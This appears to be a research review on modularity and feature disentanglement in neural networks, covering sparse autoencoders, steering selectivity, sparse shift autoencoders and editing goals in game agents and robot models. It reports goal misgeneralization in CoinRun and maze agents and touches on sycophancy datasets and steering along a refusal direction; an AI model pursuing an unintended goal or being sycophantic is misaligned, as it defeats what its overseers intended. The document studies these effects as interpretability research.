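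They also considered the less interesting explanation that their evolutionary algorithm couldn't find the modular solutions. An exact replication would have helped to decide between the explanations, and Kashtan was willing to share the original code. But the team does not appear to have published one, or a test with new goals. A later post invited readers to run the digit experiment and replicate the logic circuits, but no result from either appears in the five titles on CallumMcDougall's page for the project.

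### Sums of two digits

A reader tried a small version of the digit experiment, using gradient descent. The reader trained some networks to predict x + y throughout, and others to predict ax + by for 90 passes through the data, then x + y for the last ten. The values of a and b were nonzero whole numbers from −8 to 8, redrawn every ten passes. Nine draws from 256 possible pairs are unlikely to include a repeat, so this was close to what the team had in mind.

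The reader then held one digit fixed, varied the other, and measured how much the network's activity changed:

|v − w| / √(|v| |w|)

Here v and w are the lists of activities for two such pictures. The average score was 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with varying goals, over about four runs each. This leaves out one or two runs with varying goals that failed to learn. A lower score means that changing one digit changes the network's activities less, as we would expect if part of the network dealt only with the other digit.

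But the score is a poor measure of modularity, and the reader was not satisfied with it either. Rotating the activity doesn't change lengths or distances, so a layer with separate neurons for each digit gets the same score as a rotated layer in which every neuron responds to both. Neurons with high constant activity also lower the score, because they make v and w longer without moving them apart. The experiment suggests that varying the goal changed the network somehow, but not that it separated the digits.

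In any case, the varying goals may not have favoured holding x and y in separate neurons. The layer before the output had two neurons. One could hold x and the other y, with output weights a and b. But they could equally hold x + y and x − y, with output weights (a + b)/2 and (a − b)/2. With either arrangement, changing those two weights is enough to meet any new goal.

Sparse changes could favor the network with a neuron for each digit. If the goal changes from 2x + 3y to 5x + 3y, that network has to change only one weight, from 2 to 5, while the other has to change both, from 2.5 to 4 and from −0.5 to 1. An evolutionary algorithm that usually mutates one weight at a time would therefore adapt the first network more easily.

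Plain gradient descent gets no such advantage, because it adjusts all the weights together. If we divide the sum and difference neurons by √2, they become a rotation of the separate ones, so the output weights have to move a distance of 3 in either arrangement and the error falls at the same speed. Optimisers that scale each weight's step separately could make the speeds differ. As with the theorems on sparse shifts, something must make the learner favour the arrangement in which the changes are sparse.

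### A price on connections

One such reason is a cost on connections. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved networks on the retina task with the goal fixed at "left and right" for 25,000 generations. In one condition, selection also favoured networks with a lower total squared length of connections. Accuracy still came first, since cost affected selection only a quarter of the time. After running each condition 50 times, they moved networks that had reached perfect accuracy to the other goal and counted the generations they needed to adapt:

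| Median result, or share of runs | With connection cost | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity of the wiring (Q) | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Left and right inputs in different modules | 56% | 0% |
| A perfect detector for each side | 39% | 0% |
| Generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 3 | 65 |
| Generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 12 | 222.5 |

The connection cost did not reduce accuracy. The median network scored 100% when evolved with it and 98% without it. Clune's team also searched for the most accurate network at each combination of connection cost and modularity, and found perfect networks at every level of modularity. Selecting for accuracy alone therefore does not favor modular networks, but the perfect networks with the lowest connection cost were modular.

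Selecting for fewer connections gave similar results to selecting for shorter ones. Making mutations ten times more likely to remove a connection than to add one did not have the same effect, so a tendency to lose connections was not enough without selection for fewer or shorter ones.

Q is the weakest evidence in the table, since the connection cost raised it even on a task with no separable parts. The detectors for each side are more convincing, though most runs didn't produce a perfect pair. The faster adaptation is hard to attribute to modularity alone. Networks evolved with a connection cost had fewer connections, so evolution had fewer parameters to get right after the switch.

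Clune and colleagues also tested alternating goals without a penalty on connections. At the most effective switching rate, alternating goals produced about as much modularity as the penalty did under a fixed goal. Their mutations worked in essentially the same way as Kashtan and Alon's, so this result is good evidence that the original effect was real and that the AI Safety Camp team's failure came from some difference in method. But the effect was weaker when the goal changed slowly, while the penalty worked at every rate they tried. Using both together gave the highest modularity.

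### Blocks of tasks under gradient descent

Large modern networks learn by gradient descent, and when one task follows another they tend to overwrite what they learned before. Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, looked for conditions under which switching produces modules instead. Their simplest network computes

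y = c₁W₁x + c₂W₂x

where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are two sets of weights, and the gates c₁ and c₂ control how much each set contributes. Two tasks alternated in long blocks, and nobody told the network which task was current or when it changed.

Whether the two sets of weights specialised depended on how the gates were trained. When the gates learned at the same speed as the weights and had no penalty, both sets of weights relearned the current task in every block. Sandbrink's team then made the gates learn faster and added a penalty that kept them positive and their total close to 1. After several blocks, each set of weights specialised in one task, and the network adapted to a task switch mainly by changing the gates.

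The specialised modules come from a feedback loop rather than directly from the penalty, which two gates fixed at one half would also satisfy. Once one set of weights is slightly better at the current task, its gate opens further, so it learns more of that task while the other set changes less. The larger the difference between the sets, the faster the gates respond at the next task switch.

For a network that has already specialised, a formula gives the amount of specialisation during a switch, under some simplifying assumptions:

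w̄ = √(1 − ½(τ_c/τ_w)(1 − c̄²))

Here w̄ measures specialisation and is 1 if each set of weights holds exactly one task, c̄ is the difference between the gates, and τ_c and τ_w are the learning times of the gates and weights. Halfway through a switch, c̄ is zero, and w̄ temporarily falls to 0.71 if the gates and weights learn equally fast. In the main simulation the gates learned about 43 times faster, so w̄ falls only to 0.99 and the network retains almost all of the old task.

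Longer blocks led to more specialisation for the same total training. Sandbrink and colleagues also got specialised groups of neurons in a two-layer linear network without built-in gates, but again only with a penalty and faster learning in the second layer. In a limited test on images, they attached the gated network to a pretrained digit classifier and alternated between two ways of labelling the digits. The network soon began recovering its accuracy quickly after each switch, while a version without the constraints had to keep relearning.

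Repeating the same two tasks was enough to produce modules here, so novelty isn't always necessary, but each module held a whole task. In the main experiments, the two tasks had nothing in common, and the network stored both and selected one. In the retina task, the same solution would have one module for "left and right" and another for "left or right", and each could be entangled internally. This resembles the loophole that worried the AI Safety Camp team. When Sandbrink and colleagues tested new tasks assembled from pieces of old ones, the network adapted quickly, but they had given it a separate gate for every piece of the output.

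### Penalties without any switching

Penalizing weights also produces modules in networks trained by gradient descent on tasks that never change. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) simultaneously from the same two numbers. They added an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the size of each weight and pushes unneeded weights to zero. They then scored how concentrated each important weight's influence was on a single computation.

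In the deepest of the three hidden blocks, the median score was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a fairly strong one. The first block stayed mostly shared. When Shi's team set all but the most important weights for one rule to zero, the network still computed that rule fairly well but did worse on the others. They found a similar pattern with pairs of handwritten digits and in a small transformer.

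However, each rule had its own group of output neurons, so the design already separated the rules there. This makes it easier for the deepest block to specialise than in the retina task, where the network combines both subtasks into a single answer.

Agents that learn by trial and error can show the same effect. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports that separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement emerged as the penalty on connections increased, though performance collapsed when the penalty was too high. The modules don't always match the subtasks. In *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* (2025), recurrent networks trained with a wiring penalty formed four modules that were absent without it, but removing any one of three of these modules badly damaged several abilities.

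Penalising connections may also not be enough on its own to produce modules. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025) notes that two earlier studies of networks laid out in space needed an extra penalty or optimisation technique before modules appeared.

Training on a task with separate parts often isn't enough to make a network modular without added pressure. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (2025) gave recurrent networks two independent things to remember, and their neurons mixed the two until training explicitly penalised shared information between two groups of neurons. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024) is a partial exception. Its networks learned many tasks and reused the same patterns of activity wherever the tasks shared a subtask.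 When activity had to stay positive, clusters of neurons carried these patterns, and damaging a cluster caused specific deficits.

Most of these studies looked for modules made of whole neurons or connections. Saha and colleagues showed that a network without clear modules of this kind can still have separate subspaces, so some of the negative results may underestimate how separable the networks are for anyone editing directions instead of neurons.

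### Variation, novelty or cost

Of the three ingredients, cost has the best support. It produced modules under a fixed goal, both in evolved networks and in networks trained by gradient descent, and it worked at switching rates where variation had little effect. In simulated evolution, variation can produce modules without an explicit cost, but this depends on how often the goal changes and probably on how mutations work. Under gradient descent, Sandbrink and colleagues needed constraints on the gates as well as long blocks. Novelty is a sensible remedy for networks that become tuned to one switch, but the only direct test was the digit experiment, and its score can't show whether the digits were separate.

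The type of penalty matters too. Shi and colleagues compared L1 with L2, a penalty on squared weights closely related to ordinary weight decay. With L2, the subnetworks for each rule were larger and less accurate, and the deeper blocks were less specialised. L2 shrinks weights without removing many of them, and rotating a layer does not change the penalty. Training with ordinary weight decay may therefore put little pressure on a network to use separate neurons for each subtask, even if the task goes through thousands of sparse changes.

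## Whether separate features can be changed separately

Even if a network learns separate directions for colour and position, an engineer may be unable to change one without changing the other. *Steering* means changing a model's behaviour by adding to or overwriting its internal activity. An edit is *selective* if it changes only its target.

### Why an edit can miss

The direction that best detects a factor may be the wrong one to steer along. In the slanted version of the two-neuron layer, neuron 1 was c + 0.71p and neuron 2 was 0.71p, so neuron 1 minus neuron 2 gave colour exactly. Adding 1 to neuron 1 and subtracting 1 from neuron 2 raises the colour reading by 2, but it also lowers the position reading by 1.41. Adding to neuron 1 alone changes only the colour reading, because that is how the layer's activity moves when the colour itself changes. In a layer that is merely rotated, the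 directions for detecting and steering are the same, so this problem does not occur.

Later layers can also combine directions that are separate in an earlier layer. Suppose they turn colour c and position p into two outputs, c and p + 0.5c. Raising colour by 2 raises the first output by 2 and the second by 1. If we also raise position by 2, the second output rises by 3 in total. The effects of the two edits add up, so the edits don't interact, but the colour edit isn't selective because it changes both outputs. Sometimes a colour edit should change other outputs, such as a prediction of whether a tomato is ripe.

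Editing a direction may have almost no effect if the network doesn't use that direction, as in Saha and colleagues' motion and colour networks.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Research on facts provided early evidence that finding something in a model and changing it are different problems. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, could reproduce. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing. They first scrambled the name of the fact's subject with noise, which in one example cut the probability of placing the Space Needle in Seattle from 92% to 0.1%. They then restored the original activity in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the lost probability came back.

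The experiments mainly used ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing the weights of one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If edits work best where the model stores the fact, stronger tracing results should go with more successful edits. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

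Editing worked almost everywhere, so within most layers there was little variation in editing success for tracing to explain. On average, edits achieved 99% of the maximum possible increase in the false answer's probability at layer 6, and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. This also counts against the idea that each fact has one place where an engineer could change it.

Hase and colleagues also tried several other kinds of edit, including one designed to resemble tracing, in which the edited model had to give the correct answer despite the noise. Tracing did help predict whether that edit would succeed, but always choosing an early or middle layer would still have worked better than using tracing to choose.

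*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) reports a similar result for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. The model has 1,024 attention heads, which carry information between tokens. An earlier method made the model's answers more truthful by using probes to choose 16 heads and adding a fixed vector to each one's output. When Wang and Veitch applied the same kind of edit to 16 random heads, it often had no noticeable effect. This seems to show that the model represents truthfulness in the chosen heads.

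They then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. Editing the chosen heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning across the whole model, but so did editing many of the random sets. Of 24 heads picked at random, five worked as well as fine-tuning when edited alone, and probes did not read truthfulness especially accurately from any of those five.

These edits were less local than they sound, because although each one wrote only to the chosen heads, its strength could depend on the activity of every head in the same layer. The experiment is still a good reason not to treat a successful edit as proof that the target has its own part of the model. Having many places from which to control a behaviour may be useful to an engineer, but testing whether that behaviour is separate from others requires measuring what else the edit changes.

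### Four factors in each sentence

Aaron Mueller and colleagues did this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They used a set of grammar rules to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, and labelled each one for four factors:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

For instance, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, in the present tense, positive and about science. They could also correlate two values, such as science and positive sentiment, by including more sentences with both.

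They gave these sentences to two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, with about 70 million and 2 billion parameters. They left the models unchanged and looked for the factors inside them with probes and with several kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE turns a layer's activity h into a longer list of numbers, called features, and reconstructs the activity from them. The standard version computes

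f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

and trains to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁, where ĥ is the reconstruction. The second term is a penalty on the total size of the features, which keeps many of them at zero. A Top-K SAE instead keeps only the largest features, 128 in this study, and sets the rest to zero. The hope is that each feature will respond to one recognisable thing.

The SAE features were well separated by the usual measures. All the SAEs scored well on DCI-ES disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, while the models' own neurons did not. This may be partly because disentanglement scores tend to rise with the number of features, and the SAEs had many. Completeness was low because each factor was spread over many features, and a probe's performance generally levelled off only at about ten. This spread also lowered MCC, which counts only one feature per value.

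Probes, which learn from the labels, had by far the best MCC until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.9. The scores of probes and of SpADE, an SAE that makes weaker assumptions about how factors are arranged, held steady up to a correlation of about 0.5 and then declined.

### What else changed

For each value, such as "science", Mueller and colleagues found the feature that correlated with it most strongly and set that feature to five times its highest level in the training data. In one example, this made Gemma continue "Once upon a time" with a story about a girl born with congenital heart disease. To measure the effects systematically, the researchers used probes on the model's last layer and recorded the change in the log-odds of every value. They defined selectivity as

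selectivity of feature i = |Δ_ii| / Σ_j |Δ_ij|

where Δ_ij is the change in value j after steering the feature for value i, and the sum covers all the values of the other three factors. A score of 1 means that the side effects add up to as much as the intended effect, and higher is better. The table gives the average over features, with the best feature in brackets:

| Type of SAE | Correlation in training data | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
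|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| Standard | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |

The researchers had expected high selectivity because the disentanglement scores were high. But when they steered a standard SAE's feature in Gemma, the side effects on seven to nine other values added up to around four times the intended effect. A typical side effect was therefore about half as large as the intended effect, which is far too much for an engineer who wants to change only one thing. For the Top-K SAE in Pythia, it was nearer 15%.

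A second score, independence, measures how much each value responds to its own feature rather than to the features for other factors. Average independence for these SAEs ranged from 0.23 to 0.76. Stronger correlations in the training data didn't consistently make either score worse, so they can't be the main cause of the side effects.

Another possible cause is that the researchers steered the wrong features. They cite Arad and colleagues (2025), who found that the features that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with features chosen for their estimated influence on the last-layer probes. This made the intended effects much larger but slightly reduced selectivity and independence.

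Interactions between features don't explain the side effects either. When the researchers steered two features at once, the change in log-odds was almost exactly the sum of the changes from steering each alone, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case. They interpret this as evidence that the features act on disjoint subspaces. But effects can add up even when one edit changes several outputs. With the outputs c and p + 0.5c, for example, the effects of changing c and p add up, but changing c still changes both outputs.

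This R² is weaker evidence of disjoint subspaces than it may seem, because if the rest of the network behaves almost linearly, the effects of any two edits will add up even if both push the activity in nearly the same direction. The experiment does show that we can predict the effect of a combined edit from the effects of its parts, which is useful even when neither part is selective.

The study used simple artificial sentences and only four factors, and its selectivity scores came from edits at a single strength, five times a feature's normal maximum. Edits that strong may push a model into states it never otherwise reaches, so gentler edits might have proportionally smaller side effects. The scores also depend on probes of the last layer, which reflect the text a model writes only indirectly.

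### Learning from the differences between texts

An ordinary SAE learns from texts one at a time, and nothing guarantees its features match the true factors. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* applies the idea of sparse shifts to this problem.

A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) learns from pairs of texts. One of the paper's examples compares a "pretty pink round matte frame" with an "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each description involves five factors, but only three differ between them. Let z and z̃ be the model's last-layer activity for the two texts, and let δ = z̃ − z. If the activity is a linear function of the factors, z = Ac, then

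δ = A(c̃ − c)

and every factor that is the same in both texts cancels out. This is a real advantage, because a language model may represent far more factors than it has neurons. An SSAE has to recover only those that vary within pairs.

The SSAE has an encoder r, which turns the difference δ into a list of changes in factors, and a decoder q, which turns the list back into a difference in activity. Training looks for the r and q that

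minimise E‖δ − q(r(δ))‖² subject to E‖r(δ)‖₀ ≤ β

where ‖r(δ)‖₀ is the number of factors that the encoder marks as changed, and β limits its average. (In practice, training limits the total size of the changes, because gradient descent can't work with a count.) Suppose that half the pairs differ only in colour and half only in position. An encoder that uses the true factors marks one change per pair. An encoder that uses the rotated mixtures (c + p)/√2 and (p − c)/√2 has to mark two, so a limit of β = 1 rules it out.

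Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues proved that the best solution recovers the varying factors, apart from their order and scale, under these main conditions:

1. The model's activity is linear in the factors, and no varying factor's direction is a combination of the others'.
2. β equals the true average number of changes per pair.
3. For every factor, the pairs in which it stays the same include, between them, changes to all the other factors.

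Each column of the decoder is then a steering vector for one factor. As with mechanism sparsity, the shifts can be fairly dense. The theorem can hold even if all but one of the factors change in every pair, provided that different pairs leave different factors unchanged.

The researchers suggest that pairs are cheap to obtain, since any two prompts from a dataset could serve. This seems optimistic. Two random sentences from an encyclopaedia may differ in hundreds of ways, and the first condition can't hold if more factors vary than the layer has dimensions. Their own experiments used word pairs with known differences and existing datasets of contrasting prompts. The MCC scores for Gemma-2-2B include these:

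| Data | SSAE | Best ordinary SAE | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and French words | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated factors, one change per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies labelled by gender and profession | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The SSAE had a large lead only when the factors were correlated but changed one at a time, which is where sparse shifts should help most. On the four more realistic datasets at the bottom of the table, its lead over the best ordinary SAE was 0.01 to 0.07, and probes did better than both. The score for biographies varied a lot, with a reported spread of 0.21.

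The steering results are encouraging. Methods with a higher MCC generally produced steering vectors closer to the true difference in activity between texts that differ in one factor. A vector for turning English into French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects. In a test that steered Gemma towards female pronouns, the SSAE's vector worked at a lower strength than one from an ordinary SAE, but the test didn't check what else changed in the text. Giving the SSAE more learned variables than there were varying factors lowered MCC substantially but made steering more accurate, so a higher MCC doesn't always go with better steering.

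Mueller and colleagues, whose team included two of the SSAE's four inventors, applied their test of side effects to the method. They had expected SSAEs to find the factors better than other SAEs, and they were largely right. The SSAEs had the best or nearly the best MCC among methods trained without labels. Correlations in the training data didn't lower it, even at a correlation of 1, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this when two factors always change together.

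On average, the SSAEs steered less selectively than the Top-K SAEs, which don't use shifts, in both models and at both correlations. The SSAEs' average selectivity in Pythia was 0.29 at a correlation of 0.1 and 0.50 at 0.9. In Gemma, it was 0.37 and 0.36. A few SSAE features were much more selective than the average, and the best reached 1.29, higher than any Top-K feature in the table.

The low averages in Pythia more likely come from slightly inaccurate steering directions, as in the slanted two-neuron layer, than from later layers mixing the factors. A feature can track one factor closely while its decoder column points partly towards others. The team trained its Pythia SSAEs on the last layer, which the probes also read, so no later layer could have mixed the factors.

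### Starting from behaviour

If the features that detect a factor are often the wrong ones to steer, one remedy is to start from the model's behavior. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues group inputs by the model's response and ask which factor would have to change to move an input from one group to another.

In the main example, a language model reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters. For occupations in the middle, such as accountants, it is more likely to answer yes for men than for women. This gives four groups of biographies. Moving a biography between the two middle groups requires changing only the person's gender, and moving it from the lawyers' group to the painters' group requires changing only the occupation. A *causal differentiating concept* for two groups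 is the one factor that must change to move an input from one group to the other, and changing it is enough for at least some inputs. The method assumes that every factor plays this role for some pair of groups. This is a sparsity assumption about changes in behaviour, whereas the SMS hypothesis is about changes in data.

The method adds a small layer of learned variables ẑ after the model's last layer and trains it in two ways. The variables have to predict an input's group through a simple linear rule, which by itself recovers the factors up to a linear map and a constant shift. For each pair of groups k and l, the method also guesses a change δ_kl that affects only one variable. It then searches for an example from each group that fits the guess, minimising

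min over i, j of ‖ẑ_j − ẑ_i − δ_kl‖²

with example i from group k and example j from group l. In effect, it looks for naturally occurring pairs that differ in a single factor. Goyal and colleagues proved that the two requirements together recover the factors up to order and scale.

The researchers tested this on real biographies with simulated answers, so the groups fitted the assumption by design. On activity from Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 0.86 for disentanglement with the pairing requirement, while a version trained only to reconstruct the activity and predict the group scored 0.05. For two other models, the scores were 0.91 and 0.80 with the requirement, and 0.18 and 0.06 without it. Ordinary SAEs scored at most 0.76, even when the researchers used the true labels to choose the most predictive feature for each factor. The comparison favours the new method, as the researchers partly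 acknowledge, because the SAEs had not been trained to predict these groups.

They also applied the method to Llama's real refusals, using harmful prompts, harmless prompts, and prompts that only appear harmful. They grouped the prompts by how likely the model was to refuse and learned two variables. The three kinds of prompt lined up with the axes, which the researchers interpret as harmfulness and topic. There are no ground-truth factors to check this interpretation against. They left steering for future work, so they did not test whether moving the model's activity on a prompt along the harmfulness axis would change its refusals without changing how it handles the topic.

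## Whether a model's goal can be found and edited

Tense and sentiment are properties of a sentence, so a researcher can label them. A goal is harder to label because it shows only in what a system does across many situations. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes having a goal as a mental state that orients behaviour towards whatever is likely to achieve it. In its example, a rat may want a big yellow cheese and a small blue one, or the same big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the routes for these two goals doesn't give a sensible route to all three cheeses. To find one, the rat has to combine the goals before planning.

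This suggests calling part of a network's activity or weights a *goal representation* if changing it redirects the network's behaviour towards a different outcome without damaging the skill needed to get there. For example, an edit that makes a robot put a bowl in the cabinet instead of on the stove may have changed the robot's goal, while one that makes it drop the bowl has only damaged a skill.

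An edit can also redirect behaviour by changing a belief. If someone swaps the signs on two doors, a visitor looking for the library ends up in the gym but still wants the library. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent in a grid maze may similarly miss the target while acting sensibly on a mistaken picture of the maze. It therefore decodes the agent's picture of the maze from the agent's internal activity and judges the agent's moves against that picture.

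The source of the goal also matters. A robot that follows instructions receives its goal as input, and its internal activity has to represent that goal because different instructions require different movements. An agent trained to win one game receives no instruction, so any goal it has is fixed in its weights by training. An instructed goal can be changed by rewriting the instruction, so the case for internal editing is strongest for goals fixed in the weights, which are also the hardest to find.

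### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to earn more reward. Only the coin gave reward, and it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agents kept their skills in the new levels but did not pursue the intended goal.

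A toy formula shows why training could not prevent this. Suppose the agent heads for the point

target = a × (position of coin) + (1 − a) × (position of end)

If the coin and the end are at the same position in every training level, the target is the same for every value of a. An agent that pursues only the coin (a = 1) then earns the same reward as one that pursues only the end (a = 0), so the outcome depends on which goal is easier to learn.

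Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agents much better at pursuing it, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. Mazes required more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner, then enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, and the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

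The problem can be hard to see from success rates alone. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the standard agent's better dodging of monsters and lava.

An agent of this type may not have a single goal to find. It has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the actor moved the agent straight through it in all 114 cases, away from the place the critic rated highest.

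Moving the coin changes the scene but not the rule for reward. This can determine which goal the agent learns, but it doesn't push the network to represent that goal separately. The goal is constant across levels, and the theorems on sparse shifts don't cover constants. For the goal to be a factor, training has to change it while keeping the scene fixed, so that the rule for reward is the only mechanism that shifts. Training on modularly varying goals does this, with the aim of getting the network to form submodules for the subtasks the goals share.

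Changing the goal once is unlikely to be enough. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 96 agents to seek one coloured shape in a maze and then another, and 12 agents to seek a single goal. They tested all of them in mazes with two objects. Features of the first goal still had some influence on the agents trained on two goals, even when those features played no part in the second goal. A feature common to both goals gained influence and hindered the learning of new ones. Reversing the order of training could change an agent's preferences substantially. Brown and Young predicted these preferences well from a few hidden variables in their model of the agents' behaviour, but they did not look for those variables inside the networks.

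### Steering a mouse through a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse controlled by the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner. Three measures of distance predicted the mouse's choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The choice therefore depends partly on the layout of the maze.

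A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activity that roughly maps the maze. Eleven of these channels tracked the cheese. The researchers replaced the activity in those eleven with activity from other mazes and checked the network's preferred move at the junction where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The preferred move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the new activity came from a maze with the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

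They could also steer the mouse by raising one of the layer's 32,768 values. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, although places far from the usual route to the corner were harder to target. On 13 × 13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647 for how readily the network takes the direct path to a chosen square, and editing all eleven gave 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. Mini and colleagues describe the network's goal representations as redundant and distributed.

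Much of this looks like editing a belief about where the cheese is rather than the goal of reaching it. A mouse that follows a false signal to the wrong square may still be seeking cheese. In another experiment, the researchers subtracted the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze. The mouse became much less likely to head for the cheese, but in most of the examples it behaved as if they had removed the cheese from the picture. The edit also transferred to other mazes only when their cheese was within about two squares of the original position, whereas an edit to the desire for cheese should work wherever the cheese is.

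A vector that attracted the mouse to the top right corner is a better candidate for a goal edit, though it too came from comparing two pictures, one with a path reaching further into the corner. Adding the vector strengthened the pull of the corner, but subtracting it did not weaken that pull. When the researchers added the corner vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, they got both effects without obvious interference. This is encouraging for adjusting two goals separately, but the control was partial in each case.

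### Goals named in an instruction

The clearest results come from robots that receive their goal in words. OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model, which produces movements from a camera image and a written instruction. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, studied a version tuned on ten simulated tasks. All ten take place in one scene with the same bowl, stove and other objects, so the robot can identify its task only from the instruction. With plain instructions, it succeeded 78% of the time.

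To locate the goal, they ran the model on the same picture with two different instructions, c and d, and copied activity from the d run into the c run, a technique called patching. They measured the effect on the robot's first action as

ρ = (LD − LD_c) / (LD_d − LD_c)

where LD is the model's preference for the first action that suits d over the one that suits c. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it worked as well as changing the instruction. Patching the words of the instruction gave 0.94 at layer 8, 0.69 at layer 12 and only 0.18 at layer 16. Patching the last token before the robot acts gave 0.04 at layer 8 and 0.77 at layer 16. Somewhere between layers 12 and 16, the information that determines the first action moves from the instruction to that last token.

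They then tried to redirect the robot through whole runs:

| Edit | Layers | Runs redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector added at the instruction | 8 | 12 of 18 |
| Fixed vectors, or a single patch before acting | 12 to 20 | 0 of 158 |
| Patch at every action token | 16 | 7 of 18 |
| Patch at every action token | 24 | 15 of 18 |

The fixed vector at layer 8 is the most useful of these edits because the researchers computed it from other runs and could apply it without running the model on the new instruction. The robot completed the other task in 67% of cases, not far below its normal success rate, so the edit seems to have left its skills mostly intact.

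The single patches at later layers failed because OpenVLA produces each movement as a series of tokens. Patching the last prompt token at layer 16 transferred 95% of the movement's first component but at most 4% of each of the other five, since the later action tokens could still draw on the unedited instruction. This doesn't explain why fixed vectors failed even when the researchers added them at every action token. The later layers may no longer hold a goal that stays constant through the run, but mostly the next movement, which changes from moment to moment.

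When told not to do a task, the robot still did it in 95 of 120 runs (79%) and stalled in the other 25. In 92 matched cases, it completed the task 76 times when told not to and 81 times when told to, a difference small enough to be chance. A linear probe could detect the word "not" perfectly at layer 4, yet the model's activity still indicated the forbidden task. None of the ten instructions used for tuning contained a negation, so, as in CoinRun, the training data never required the robot to learn the distinction being tested.

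The robot's goals also may not be made entirely of reusable parts. In five of 24 runs with new combinations of object and destination, it performed a similar task from training instead, for instance putting the bowl on the stove when the instruction named the cream cheese.

These samples are small. Most of the edits covered three pairs of tasks, and a result of 0 out of 18 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 18%. There was also no comparison model trained without varied goals, so we can't tell whether OpenVLA's goal is editable because the model had to rely on its instructions.

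### A scene that gives the goal away

Perales Valdes and Garg (2026), in *Editing the Goal*, edited a different robot model, π0.5, and found a case where the goal had not varied independently of the scene. In one set of ten tasks, the model succeeded in 61 of 100 runs without any instruction, because the layout was often enough to show what it should do. They therefore used only scenes where the model usually failed without an instruction.

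Each edit replaced the sparse autoencoder features of one goal word with those of another, for example turning "stove" into "wooden cabinet", and left the written instruction unchanged. The best edits redirected the robot in 20 of 20 runs, while random edits of the same kind in that scene never did. When an edit failed, the robot usually completed its original task, so the edits rarely damaged its skills.

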